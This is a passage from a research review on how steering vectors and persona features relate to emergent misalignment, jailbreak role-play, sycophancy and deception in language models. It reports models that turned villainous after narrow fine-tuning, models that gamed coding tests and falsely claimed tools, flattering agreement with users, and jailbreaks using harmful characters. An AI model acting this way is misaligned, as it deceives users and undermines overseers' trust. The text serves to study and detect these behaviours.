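Of the other nine features, six involve sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews, and three involve fiction or first-person narrative. This seems to support the register reading, but the selection may have favoured such features because the researchers ranked them using models trained on insecure code and on obviously wrong advice. That advice was often cartoonish, like telling people never to see a doctor. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were slightly more misaligned, yet gave fewer absurd answers and had less activity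 in the feature for sarcasm in fiction. A comic tone and malice can therefore vary separately, at least to some extent.

Lying may involve a feature separate from the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, and it became more likely to give confident answers that would have required tools it did not have. A feature that responds to one character deceiving another increased this behaviour in the original model, but the toxic persona feature did not.

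### Villains in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, to exclude changes that any medical or legal training would cause. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, and features for refusal and assistant identity became less active. This mixture resembles the one in the evil-assistant vector, although they used no evil-assistant prompt.

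Vetter and colleagues selected roughly 30 features in each model, and about a fifth of them caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, a feature for a jailbreak character in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment in the three models for which they report averages, so steering with just any feature that fine-tuning had changed was not enough to cause it.

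In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced different villains from the same prompt. One villain wanted the world to worship it, another preached rigid gender roles, and a third wrote like the leader of a mass movement. The last two seem closer to the zealot, a type that was rare in the stories about Alex. This suggests that there are several evil character types, each with its own direction, rather than a single evil persona.

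The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features. They found many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Fine-tuning did reliably misalign them when it used question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material. A persona account can explain the difference, because a villainous answer in the assistant's place is much stronger evidence about who the assistant is than a story about a villain. The artificial phrasing of the pairs could also explain it, and Vetter and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

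### How far a misalignment direction is shared

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a direction more simply in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They averaged a misaligned model's activations separately over its misaligned and aligned answers, then subtracted one average from the other. Both sets of answers came from the same model, with no character in the prompt. They report that adding the direction made an aligned model misaligned, and that removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Directions from models trained on different data were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

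Other papers have found similar agreement. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.81 between directions for harmful behaviour from models trained on legal and security data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, the models trained on bad financial and sports advice also became more inclined towards misaligned answers written by a third model, which was trained on bad medical advice. We would expect this if all three models had moved towards the same character, but also if they had only learned the same style of bad advice.

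Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by changing the format of the training data. They put medical advice into code, for example as a function that wrongly decides who may donate blood. They also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, which can cause misalignment even though it contains nothing harmful.

| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
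|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and medical advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The directions agree closely when the training data look like conversation and much less when one set looks like code. Steering experiments led to the same conclusion. Removing the medical model's own direction from the Olmo model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%. Removing a general misalignment direction should not have raised the rate. The high cosine between the medical-advice and unpopular-tastes directions is harder to interpret. Both datasets could imply the same kind of perverse speaker, but both are also conversational,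 and format alone may explain much of the agreement.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, and suggests that some reported misalignment may reflect artefacts of the datasets and evaluations. Internal changes in its models went back and forth during training, regardless of whether the models were becoming more or less aligned.

### Real malice or a kind of character

These results support two interpretations of the prompted evil vectors. The vectors may capture something that also drives malicious behaviour when nobody asks for it. Another possibility is that models store misalignment as a type of character, in which case trying to remove the persona while keeping the concept may be a mistake.

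The first has a fair amount of support. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves models along the prompted vectors. Evil vectors from stories about Alex also steer a chat model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives more direct evidence, using prompts that mention no villain. Nadaf ran a Qwen model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. The main differences in activation span a subspace, defined by a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

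The answers were identical, so their wording cannot explain the directions. Nadaf also found that about 82% of the subspace lay outside a similar subspace for style. The overlap was still far above chance, though, and the style contrasts may not have included villainous talk. The prompts describe a reckless speaker, so they do not separate recklessness from a reckless character. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning more generally. All of these results come from one model.

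The best evidence for the second interpretation concerns why fine-tuning activates a villainous persona. Wang and colleagues found that steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made every set of incorrect advice easier for it to predict, and almost every set of correct advice harder. Moving towards a bad character is therefore a quick way for a model to fit bad examples. Similarly, Beckmann and Butlin call persona vectors "gateway features" because a small shift along one of them brings out many related behaviours at once.

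When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". The training supplied only a score, so it gave the model no villainous text to copy. However, these names resemble well-known jailbreaks, and the model may have learned to describe itself this way from them.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers weaker support. In a model fine-tuned to be evil, jailbreaks that suited its character strongly activated the evil vector, while direct malicious requests left it near baseline. But the comparison used jailbreaks that had succeeded and direct requests that had failed. If the failed requests produced mostly refusals, a direction for harmful content would show the same pattern.

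Li and colleagues argue against both interpretations, at least in their general forms. Their fine-tuned models gave more evil answers when the prompt was closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 across four models, compared with −0.08 for the same models under an evil system prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

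The models behind that average varied widely. Under the evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. A prompted model is also instructed to be evil in every answer, while a fine-tuned model may adopt the character only when a question resembles its training. The results are strong evidence against a complete switch to one evil persona, but they don't rule out a character that appears only in some contexts.

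If the second interpretation is right, a harmful model that barely resembles a villain would be hard to detect with these directions. The GPT-4o model that learned to cheat on coding tests partly tests this. It gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model that had not learned to cheat, though less active than in the openly malicious models. The feature's activity was therefore some sign of misconduct even without obvious villainy, although steering with the feature did not reproduce the model's false claims about tools.

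## The Assistant Axis and what 275 characters share

The first section assumed that playing any character moves a model's activations away from the default assistant along a common direction, u. If every character moved the model a different way, a contrast would have no general role component to pick up. In *The Assistant Axis* (ICML 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this common direction by having three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters.

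### Building the axis

The characters range from a gamer and an editor to an oracle, a ghost and a hive. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list and wrote five system prompts for each character. Each model then answered the same 240 questions under each of the five prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per character. One question was about how it views people who take credit for others' work. For the default assistant, the models answered the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself".

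A judge model labeled an answer fully in role if the model playing the character never mentioned being an AI, and somewhat in role if it still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers dropped the rest and averaged the activations over all answer tokens separately for each group, so a robot could yield one vector for "fully robot" and another for "somewhat robot". The 275 characters yielded between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

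The Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

a = h(default) − (1/K) × Σ h(k)

Here h(default) is the default assistant's average activation, h(k) is the vector for character k, and the sum runs over the K vectors that were fully in role. The axis points towards the assistant, so u points the opposite way.

This subtraction would give a direction even if the characters had nothing in common. Better evidence comes from a principal component analysis of the character vectors, which did not include the default assistant. Lu and colleagues then placed the assistant on the first component, where it lay only 3% of the way in from one end of the characters' range. On the next nine components it lay between 27% and 50% of the way in. The characters also had a similar order along the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. So these characters seem to differ mainly in how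 much they resemble the assistant.

The axis and the first component are similar but not interchangeable. Their cosine similarity was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer, where the researchers took most of their measurements. At 0.71, about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The agreement fails in at least one model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest and the default assistant did not lie at one end. For this reason, Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means.

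### Consultants, leviathans and 240 traits

The researchers also built vectors for 240 traits with Chen and colleagues' method. The table lists the characters at each end of the first component and some of the traits that aligned most strongly with the Assistant Axis.

| What they compared | Assistant end | Far end |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, Qwen | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
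| Characters, Llama 3.3 | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | Ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |
| Traits, Qwen | Transparent, grounded, flexible | Enigmatic, subversive, dramatic |

Role-play is therefore a matter of degree. Prompting a model to play a consultant should add little role-play to a contrast with the default assistant, while prompting it to play a leviathan should add a lot.

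The traits are more worrying for anyone who wants a vector for honesty or evil. Transparency is close to honesty, and villains are usually subversive, so a vector for either honesty or evil could easily overlap with the axis. But the trait vectors also come from prompts, and a model told to be subversive may have to stop acting like its usual self. The alignment therefore shows that the traits and the axis are related under this kind of prompt, but it doesn't show why.

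### How the axis enters a trait vector

Suppose a researcher contrasts character k with the default assistant:

d(k) = h(k) − h(default)

By definition, averaging d(k) over all K vectors gives exactly −a. The average contrast between a character and the assistant therefore contains the whole axis, whatever trait the researcher chose the character to show. How much of the axis a particular contrast contains depends on how far that character lies from the assistant, which the researcher can measure with a dot product.

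An example from the same paper shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen each of the 275 roles with an unrelated question, recorded where its answer fell on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The angel and the demon were at similar distances from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. Subtracting the assistant from the demon would produce a vector that includes the demon's whole displacement along the axis, while subtracting the angel instead would cancel most of that displacement and keep the difference between malice and benevolence.

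The "evil assistant" prompt is more like the first of these subtractions, so we expect Chen and colleagues' evil vector to have a sizable component along the axis.

### Invented lives and mystical economists

Lu and colleagues used steering to test what the axis does. They chose 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually played while still saying they were AIs. They then asked the models questions like "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" while moving the activations away from the assistant end.

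In the role of an economist, Qwen said without steering that a team at Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering made all three models give up their assistant identity more often. Qwen mostly claimed to be human, Gemma mostly took on non-human identities, and Llama did each about equally often.

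Stronger steering could make the models talk in a theatrical, mystical style. Gemma, told to act as a judge who follows precedent, called itself "the gavel" and spoke of the fires of the Legal Forge. Llama, told to be a planner, described gazing into the cosmos and then gave its name as Ka'zion. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, writes in its summary of the research that this style can appear "regardless of the prompt", and suggests that it may be a shared behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing".

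None of these prompts asked for poetry, so the style must come from the steering. This could also help explain why theatrical villains appear when researchers steer with an evil vector. If the vector contains much of the axis, some of the theatrical style may come from the role component and have little to do with evil.

However, the mystical style may depend on which characters were on the list. An average that includes bards, prophets and ghosts will contain some of the way they talk, and a list of plumbers and accountants might have produced a plainer style at the extreme. Steering Qwen with the first component instead of the axis gave more human biographies and less mysticism, which suggests that the mystical style is partly separable from leaving the assistant role.

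### The axis before post-training

Base models seem to contain much of this axis already. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the answers the chat version wrote in each role, and built character vectors from the base model's activations. The two models' first components had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and their vectors for each character had cosine similarities above 0.99.

The two models read exactly the same text, though, so they may agree mainly because of differences in the text itself, such as the obvious ones between a bard's answer and a consultant's. The result shows that pre-training is enough for a model to represent these differences, but not whether the model represents them as different speakers or as different styles.

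In a second experiment, which did not rely on those answers, the researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the corresponding base models, and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the models described their own traits, they mentioned friendliness and kindness more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the training text, and later picks up associations such as being an AI.

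This weakens the earlier argument that evil vectors from a base model, such as those from the stories about Alex, are unlikely to encode a departure from the assistant. If a base model already has a direction that runs from helpful professionals to mystics and outcasts, a kind Alex and an evil Alex could lie at different points along it. Nobody has measured this in OLMo, the model that continued those stories.

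### Conversations that move the model without a character

Some conversations shift a model along the axis even though nobody asks it to play a character. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and gave the three chat models no system prompt. The models stayed close to the default assistant when helping with code, but drifted away when a user disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about whether they were conscious.

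The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variance. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

Two contrasting prompts can differ in role even if neither names a character. Suppose a researcher studying sycophancy collects flattering answers from conversations with distressed users and frank answers from conversations about code. The resulting vector would probably have a component along the Assistant Axis. Matching the topic and the user's mood across the two sets would help prevent this.

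### Thirty-one languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages on Qwen 3 32B, using 30 of the characters and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the axis doesn't depend on having all 275 characters. The study didn't test whether a list without fantastical characters would give the same axis, because its random sample of 30 included an angel, a genie and a shaman.

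Yoo and colleagues also built an assistant vector with Chen and colleagues' method. It had a cosine of 0.831 with the published axis, which means that about 69% of its squared length lay along the axis. The two vectors are not independent, because Yoo and colleagues contrasted the assistant with five characters from the far end of the axis itself. A high cosine was therefore likely from the start. The result does show that Chen and colleagues' procedure can return mostly the Assistant Axis when the contrast sets the assistant against characters very unlike it. An evil assistant is probably less extreme than those five characters, so its vector may contain less of the axis.

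The axes for other languages differed a lot from the English one:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two separate English extractions | 0.969 |
| Spanish and English | 0.911 |
| Average of the 30 other languages and English | 0.743 |
| Chinese and English | 0.621 |
| Swahili and English | 0.378 |
| Two separate Swahili extractions | 0.886 |

The two extractions for Swahili agreed well with each other, so noise does not explain its low figure. Languages with less text on the web generally had shorter axes that were less like the English one. This could be partly because Qwen plays characters less convincingly in those languages. The judge rated 82% of answers as fully in role in the languages with the most web text, but only 38% in those with the least. Yet the pattern hardly changed when Yoo and colleagues used all the answers, including those the judge had rejected. GPT-5.6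 Sol wrote the translations and no native speakers checked them, so some of the differences may come from the prompts.

An axis from English prompts is a poor guide to the role component of a vector built in Swahili. The English axis was about 23 units long, while a typical activation was between 123 and 184 units long, depending on the language. The average character therefore moves the model substantially.

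Yoo and colleagues also looked at which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's final choice of words. At the assistant end, they mostly found words like "recommendations", "assistance" and "support". At the far end, they mostly found Chinese literary words, such as those for "eternal" and "ancient". The lists are noisy, and the far end also included German erotic vocabulary in most languages. But they match the steering results in showing that the axis separates practical prose from poetic prose, as well as the assistant from other characters.

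### Leaving the assistant for an ordinary user

When a model stops being the assistant, it can also take on a much more ordinary role than those at the far end of the axis. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* studies one such role, the user asking for help. Its vector, introduced in the first section, contrasts the assistant and user roles across 720 dialogues.

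The researchers compared this vector with directions for 20 assistant-like traits, which they built with Lu and colleagues' procedure. Most of the cosines were negative, especially for accommodating, rational and cooperative, so becoming the user means moving away from the assistant. But the cosines were modest in size, and the directions for a few traits, including patience and deference, pointed slightly towards the user.

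Adding the user vector at one layer of a Qwen 3.5 model made its messages shorter and more casual, unlike the theatrical speech of the mystics. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely a message resembled a real user's, adding the vector raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.05. Moving away from the assistant therefore doesn't always produce theatrical speech, and the register of role-play depends on the role.

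The vector also shows that register is hard to remove by matching texts. The researchers took the activations at the first token of each reflection, before either role had written much, so the wording of the reflections could hardly have affected the vector. Adding the vector still changed the length and formality of the model's writing. The model seems to prepare a manner of speech as soon as it takes on a role, so some of M may remain in a vector even when the text on both sides is the same.

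Strong steering also exaggerated the role of a confused student. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* reports that the steered model expressed doubt in 57% of its messages, compared with 34% for real students and 39% for the unsteered model. It also became less faithful to the particular student it was supposed to play. Since steering can caricature roles other than villains, a caricatured villain is weak evidence about what an evil vector encodes.

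### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the axis

Developers train the default assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to write clearly, so subtracting the average character from it leaves these qualities in the axis as well as its role.

Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks using 1,100 prompts that gave the model a character willing to do harm, such as a violent extremist, and then asked a related question. The models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5% when the same questions came without a character. Steering the models towards the assistant lowered the rate considerably, mostly because they redirected their answers to something harmless, and only slightly because they refused more often.

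The researchers also tried a gentler method, activation capping, which sets a minimum for how far the activation h lies along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum value allowed for h · v. The formula raises h · v to τ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With τ near the assistant's usual value, capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of general ability.

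A change in either role or harmlessness could explain these results. A model that stops playing an extremist has no reason to answer like one, but a model that became more harmless would also change its answer. In one conversation that helps to separate these explanations, a user told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. With capping, Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused to help. Capping removed the harm and left the role largely in place, which would be strange if the axis measured only role-play. But this is a single example, and the role had presumably weakened too, since Qwen was playing a criminal less convincingly.

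The angel lies as far from the assistant as the demon does. If the axis measured only harmlessness, the angel should be at the assistant's end. The axis is probably best described as a mixture of role, harmlessness and tone, in proportions that nobody has measured. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single straight line can fully represent the assistant.

Because of this mixture, a large overlap between the axis and a trait vector is ambiguous. An honesty vector might overlap with the axis because its prompts involve acting, or because the assistant is more honest than most of the 275 characters. Removing the axis from that vector could therefore remove some of the honesty along with the role-play.

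## Vectors from sceptics, salesmen and spin doctors

A researcher who wants a vector for flattery or deceit can name an occupation or social role instead of a trait. A sceptic doubts what people say, and a spin doctor misleads them. But each also has a way of talking, and neither is the default assistant. As with the angel and the demon, which of these differences stay in the vector depends on what the researcher subtracts from the role.

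### A sycophancy vector with no character in it

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether vectors for roles such as a sceptic can reduce sycophancy as effectively as a vector built for that purpose. They built the latter by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which compares two answers to the same question. In each of about 2,000 questions, the user has an opinion and the model must choose between options A and B, one of which matches that opinion. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the matching answers and for the others.

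Both sides share the question, the user and the default assistant, and differ only in the chosen option. If the agreeing answer isn't usually the same letter, R and M should both be close to zero, which makes CAA a good persona-free comparison. But its questions come from datasets about politics and language research, where many answers are matters of opinion, so the answer labelled "honest" may just be the one the user disagrees with. The vector may therefore represent agreement in general, including agreement with users who are right.

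A sycophancy vector probably represents more than agreement on matters of taste. In 2023, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* reported that adding sycophancy vectors to Llama-2-7B-chat made it more eager to please users but less factually accurate. In a related example, a Llama chat model steered this way agreed with a vegan that eating meat should not be allowed, while still calling itself a helpful and honest assistant. So a model can become more sycophantic without leaving its usual role.

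### Sceptics, judges and peacekeepers

The role vectors came from the collection that Lu and colleagues published with the Assistant Axis. They were not extracted with sycophancy in mind. Each is the model's average activation in the role minus its average as the default assistant, scaled to length 1. Kelkar and colleagues chose this subtraction because it keeps the role's whole displacement from the assistant, and they wanted to move the models away from a default that is itself sycophantic.

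They picked three critical roles (sceptic, devil's advocate and judge) and three conformist ones (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator), and steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B at a middle layer. The test used 300 philosophical questions on which the user states a view. Each appeared in both answer orders, because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A. The main measure was the sycophancy logit:

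sycophancy logit = log p(answer the user favours) − log p(other answer)

A fall of 0.7 halves the odds of the sycophantic answer. The researchers also counted how often the model preferred that answer. They tuned each vector's steering strength on separate questions, but 12% to 15% of the test questions in each of three runs also appeared in another run's tuning set.

| Vector | Gemma: change in logit | Gemma: change in rate (points) | Qwen: change in logit | Qwen: change in rate (points) |
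|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Peacekeeper | −0.05 | +1.8 | −0.71 | +0.1 |
| Collaborator | +0.05 | +1.7 | −0.03 | −1.7 |
| Pacifist | +0.10 | +0.3 | Text broke down | Text broke down |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

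Without steering, Gemma had a logit of 1.01 and preferred the sycophantic answer 59.7% of the time, while Qwen had a logit of 3.00 and preferred it 84% of the time. The random vectors in the table have the same strength and sign as the vectors for the critical roles.

The role vectors clearly rival CAA on this test, but how closely depends on the measure. Measured by the logit, the critical roles achieved on average 68% of CAA's reduction on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by the rate, they achieved about 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The judge vector accounts for much of the gap between the two measures on Qwen. It greatly lowered the typical odds of a sycophantic answer, from about 20 to 1 to a little under 4 to 1, but the model still usually preferred that answer.

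### Doubting the user or leaving the assistant

If the default assistant is sycophantic, any departure from it might reduce sycophancy, whether or not the new role is sceptical. The conformist roles test this, because they also depart from the assistant.

On Gemma, steering towards them had almost no effect. The judge vector had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the peacekeeper vector, higher than with either of the other critical roles. What these two vectors share, such as a shift away from the assistant persona, can't easily explain why only the judge vector of the two reduced sycophancy. All three critical roles also lay 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average random vector. This is fairly good evidence that something specific to the critical roles matters in Gemma.

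The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. Random vectors also lowered its sycophancy, and their effects varied so much that those of the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. CAA did no better against random vectors of the same strength and sign. Qwen's sycophancy may simply be easy to disrupt, since every vector that left its text intact lowered the logit, including those for the peacekeeper and collaborator, which the tuning procedure had set to steer away from the role.

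Kelkar and colleagues left four other vectors out of their main analysis but reported the results. Two of these were for a scientist and a contrarian. Steering towards these roles reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but steering away from them reduced it on Qwen. It is hard to see why steering a model away from a contrarian role would make it disagree more. The Assistant Axis lowered Qwen's logit by 2.41, more than CAA did. If the researchers used the axis with its published sign, it moved the model towards the assistant and the sceptic vector moved it away, yet both reduced sycophancy.

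Register has less scope to affect the main result, because the model only chooses a letter and sceptical phrasing cannot raise its score. The vector does change phrasing in longer answers. When a user presented John Locke's philosophy as his own, Gemma without steering flattered him. With the sceptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but its choice between A and B on that item did not change.

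A vector that made a model contradict everything would also score well on this test, so the researchers gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the sceptic or judge vector, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did with CAA and without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three cases were unresolved. An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* had reported that the role vectors, unlike CAA, preserved accuracy when the user was right. That advantage disappeared when an AI reviewer reread the answers, because the original keyword count had missed correct ones, such as CAA's plain agreement that 2 + 2 = 4, which it classed as hedging. The reviewer knew which vector had produced each answer, and many saved answers were cut short, so even the corrected result is preliminary.

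### What a cosine near zero leaves open

The sceptic vector hardly overlaps with the CAA vector, so a sign-reversed CAA component is unlikely to explain why it works. Every role vector had a cosine with CAA between −0.17 and 0.17, and on Qwen the largest was about 0.11 in absolute value. Even at 0.17, only about 3% of a role vector's squared length lies along the CAA vector.

Two vectors can be orthogonal and still have the same effect on a logit. For small changes, adding v to the activations changes the logit by about g · v, where g is the gradient, meaning how sensitive the logit is to each number in the activations. If there are only two numbers and g = (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, yet each raises the logit by 1. Their effect depends on each vector's dot product with g, which the cosine between them doesn't measure.

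The cosines give a rough estimate of how much the overlap with CAA contributes. On Gemma, the critical roles' cosines with CAA were zero or positive. CAA points towards sycophancy, so the overlap should increase sycophancy slightly if it has any effect. On Qwen, the cosines were negative. Adding 200 units of reversed CAA lowered the logit by 1.97, and a role vector added at a strength of 200 would include at most about 22 such units. If the effect is proportional to the strength, the overlap would explain a drop of at most about 0.2 out of the 1.7 to 2.3 observed.

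Kelkar and colleagues warn, however, that a small component can have a disproportionately large influence on later layers. A result on Gemma hints at this, since the contrarian vector reduced sycophancy significantly but the part of it orthogonal to CAA did not. But the full contrarian vector was itself rather weak, and the test of the orthogonal part used a single run.

Differences in extraction method may also lower the cosine. CAA compares activations at one point in a multiple-choice question, while the role vectors average over every token of long answers to unrelated questions. Two vectors could therefore encode the same tendency to disagree but differ because of the format. They could also point in different directions yet affect the same components in later layers. The low cosine shows that the researchers steered in a different direction, but not that the model used a different mechanism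 or that the sceptic vector contains only role-play. Settling this would require steering with the overlapping and orthogonal parts separately, at matched strengths and with random vectors for comparison.

### An honest mechanic and a car salesman

Replacing the default assistant with a second character changes what a role vector contains. A software engineer new to interpretability tried this informally on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model, to find a vector for paltering (misleading people with true statements). One system prompt described an honest mechanic who states any flaw clearly, and the other described a car salesman who must sell the car and "spin flaws as features". The engineer averaged the difference between the two prompts over only five questions, each involving a known flaw such as worn-out brakes.

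Adding the salesman-minus-mechanic vector to answers about cars worked roughly as intended. As the vector's strength increased, the model went from stating the car's flaw to softening it, and then to presenting it as an advantage. At still higher strengths, the text began to degrade.

On other subjects, subtracting the vector tended to make the model drop whatever character it was playing. As a "hater" or an enthusiast reviewing a product, it would instead report how long the battery lasted. As a recruiter told to mock and reject every candidate, it began to assess a strong one on the facts. But adding the vector didn't produce skilful paltering. When the model assessed a clearly unqualified candidate, a vector for spin should have made it argue for hiring them, but its answer turned into high-pressure rhetoric and then became incoherent.

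The engineer concluded that the vector captures rhetorical performance rather than deceit. This combines the role and register readings, and it fits the prompts, since the mechanic only has to report what he sees, much as an assistant would, while the salesman has to perform. If so, subtracting the vector would move the model back towards its usual behaviour. Lu and colleagues found something similar in larger models, where steering towards the assistant weakened harmful characters and steering far away from it produced theatrical speech. Nobody has measured whether the salesman vector overlaps with an Assistant Axis in this small model.

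There are at least two other explanations. Every flaw was stated in the system prompt, so the mechanic's side of the contrast may represent repeating facts from the prompt. Subtracting the vector would then restore the battery life without affecting role-play itself. The asymmetry may also be a general feature of steering. Izawa and colleagues found that text became incoherent faster when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, whatever the trait.

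The experiment is too small to distinguish between these. The engineer judged the answers by eye, mostly without fixing the random seed, and compared the vector with only one random vector of the same length, which did not bring back literal reporting. That result is mildly encouraging, but the idea that the vector encodes performance is still a hypothesis. A second salesman who openly admits the flaws would be a better contrast to the first than the mechanic is, because both sides would then share the same job and much of the sales talk.

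### Fifteen characters who keep records or hide them

Mahadik and Skapars used many more characters, and aimed at detection rather than steering. Ordinary deception probes often fail on new datasets, so they wanted to know whether a probe would transfer better if it were given only the differences between honest and deceptive characters.

The eight deceptive characters include a spin doctor, a broker, a gatekeeper and a cover-up operator. The seven honest ones include an ombudsman, a whistleblower, a fact checker and an archivist. In each role and as the default assistant, Llama 3.2 3B answered ten questions about leaving things out, such as whether a report on a failure should mention causes that implicate the writer. The researchers averaged each character's activations over its answers, subtracted the mean of all the characters from each average, and ran principal component analysis on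 the results.

Subtracting the mean removes most of the role difference, much as contrasting an honest person with a dishonest one does. The only role difference left is how far each character is from the default assistant. When Mahadik and Skapars later built a combined axis for deception and sycophancy, they left the default assistant out of the component analysis, so its distance from the characters could not affect the result.

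Register does not cancel in this way, because the model writes each answer itself and a spin doctor talks differently from an ombudsman. A broker sees information as leverage, while an archivist cares about the integrity of the record. The deceptive characters all have jobs that involve managing information, and the honest ones mostly have jobs that involve preserving or disclosing it, so averaging over the characters would keep these ways of talking. The set lacks characters such as an archivist who quietly destroys records or a spin doctor who discloses everything, who would help to separate the concept from the job.

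The concept is also narrower than the word "deception" suggests. All ten questions concern omission, and several of the deceptive characters avoid saying anything false. The plausible denier, for instance, gives technically defensible half-disclosures. A direction derived from these characters could capture concealment better than outright lying.

For sycophancy, the researchers contrasted five characters who please people, including a flatterer and a cheerleader, with five who don't, including a sceptic and a contrarian. Kelkar and colleagues subtracted the default assistant to get their sceptic vector, but here both sides are characters, so less of the effect of role-playing should remain in the vector. It probably still includes cheerfulness, since a cheerleader is much more cheerful than a blunt adviser.

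### Better transfer, with some losses

Mahadik and Skapars tested the directions on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The deception datasets include lies told on instruction, role-play scenarios and choices under pressure. Without any training on these datasets, the first component and the plain difference between harmful and harmless characters both detected the behaviour to a useful extent. This is some evidence that the directions capture more than register, because many of the test answers have nothing to do with office records.

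They then trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on all the others for the same behaviour. Some probes used the raw activations, and others used only the activations' positions along the first few persona components. The persona probes did better on most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where the raw probes had transferred badly. They did worse on some pairs where the raw probes already worked well, including some where the training and test data came from the same dataset.

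For sycophancy, the datasets formed two clusters. Raw probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, and most of the gains were in transfer between clusters. The combined axis also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. Individual gains and losses are uncertain because some of the test sets were tiny. The smallest had 22 answers, which gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.1.

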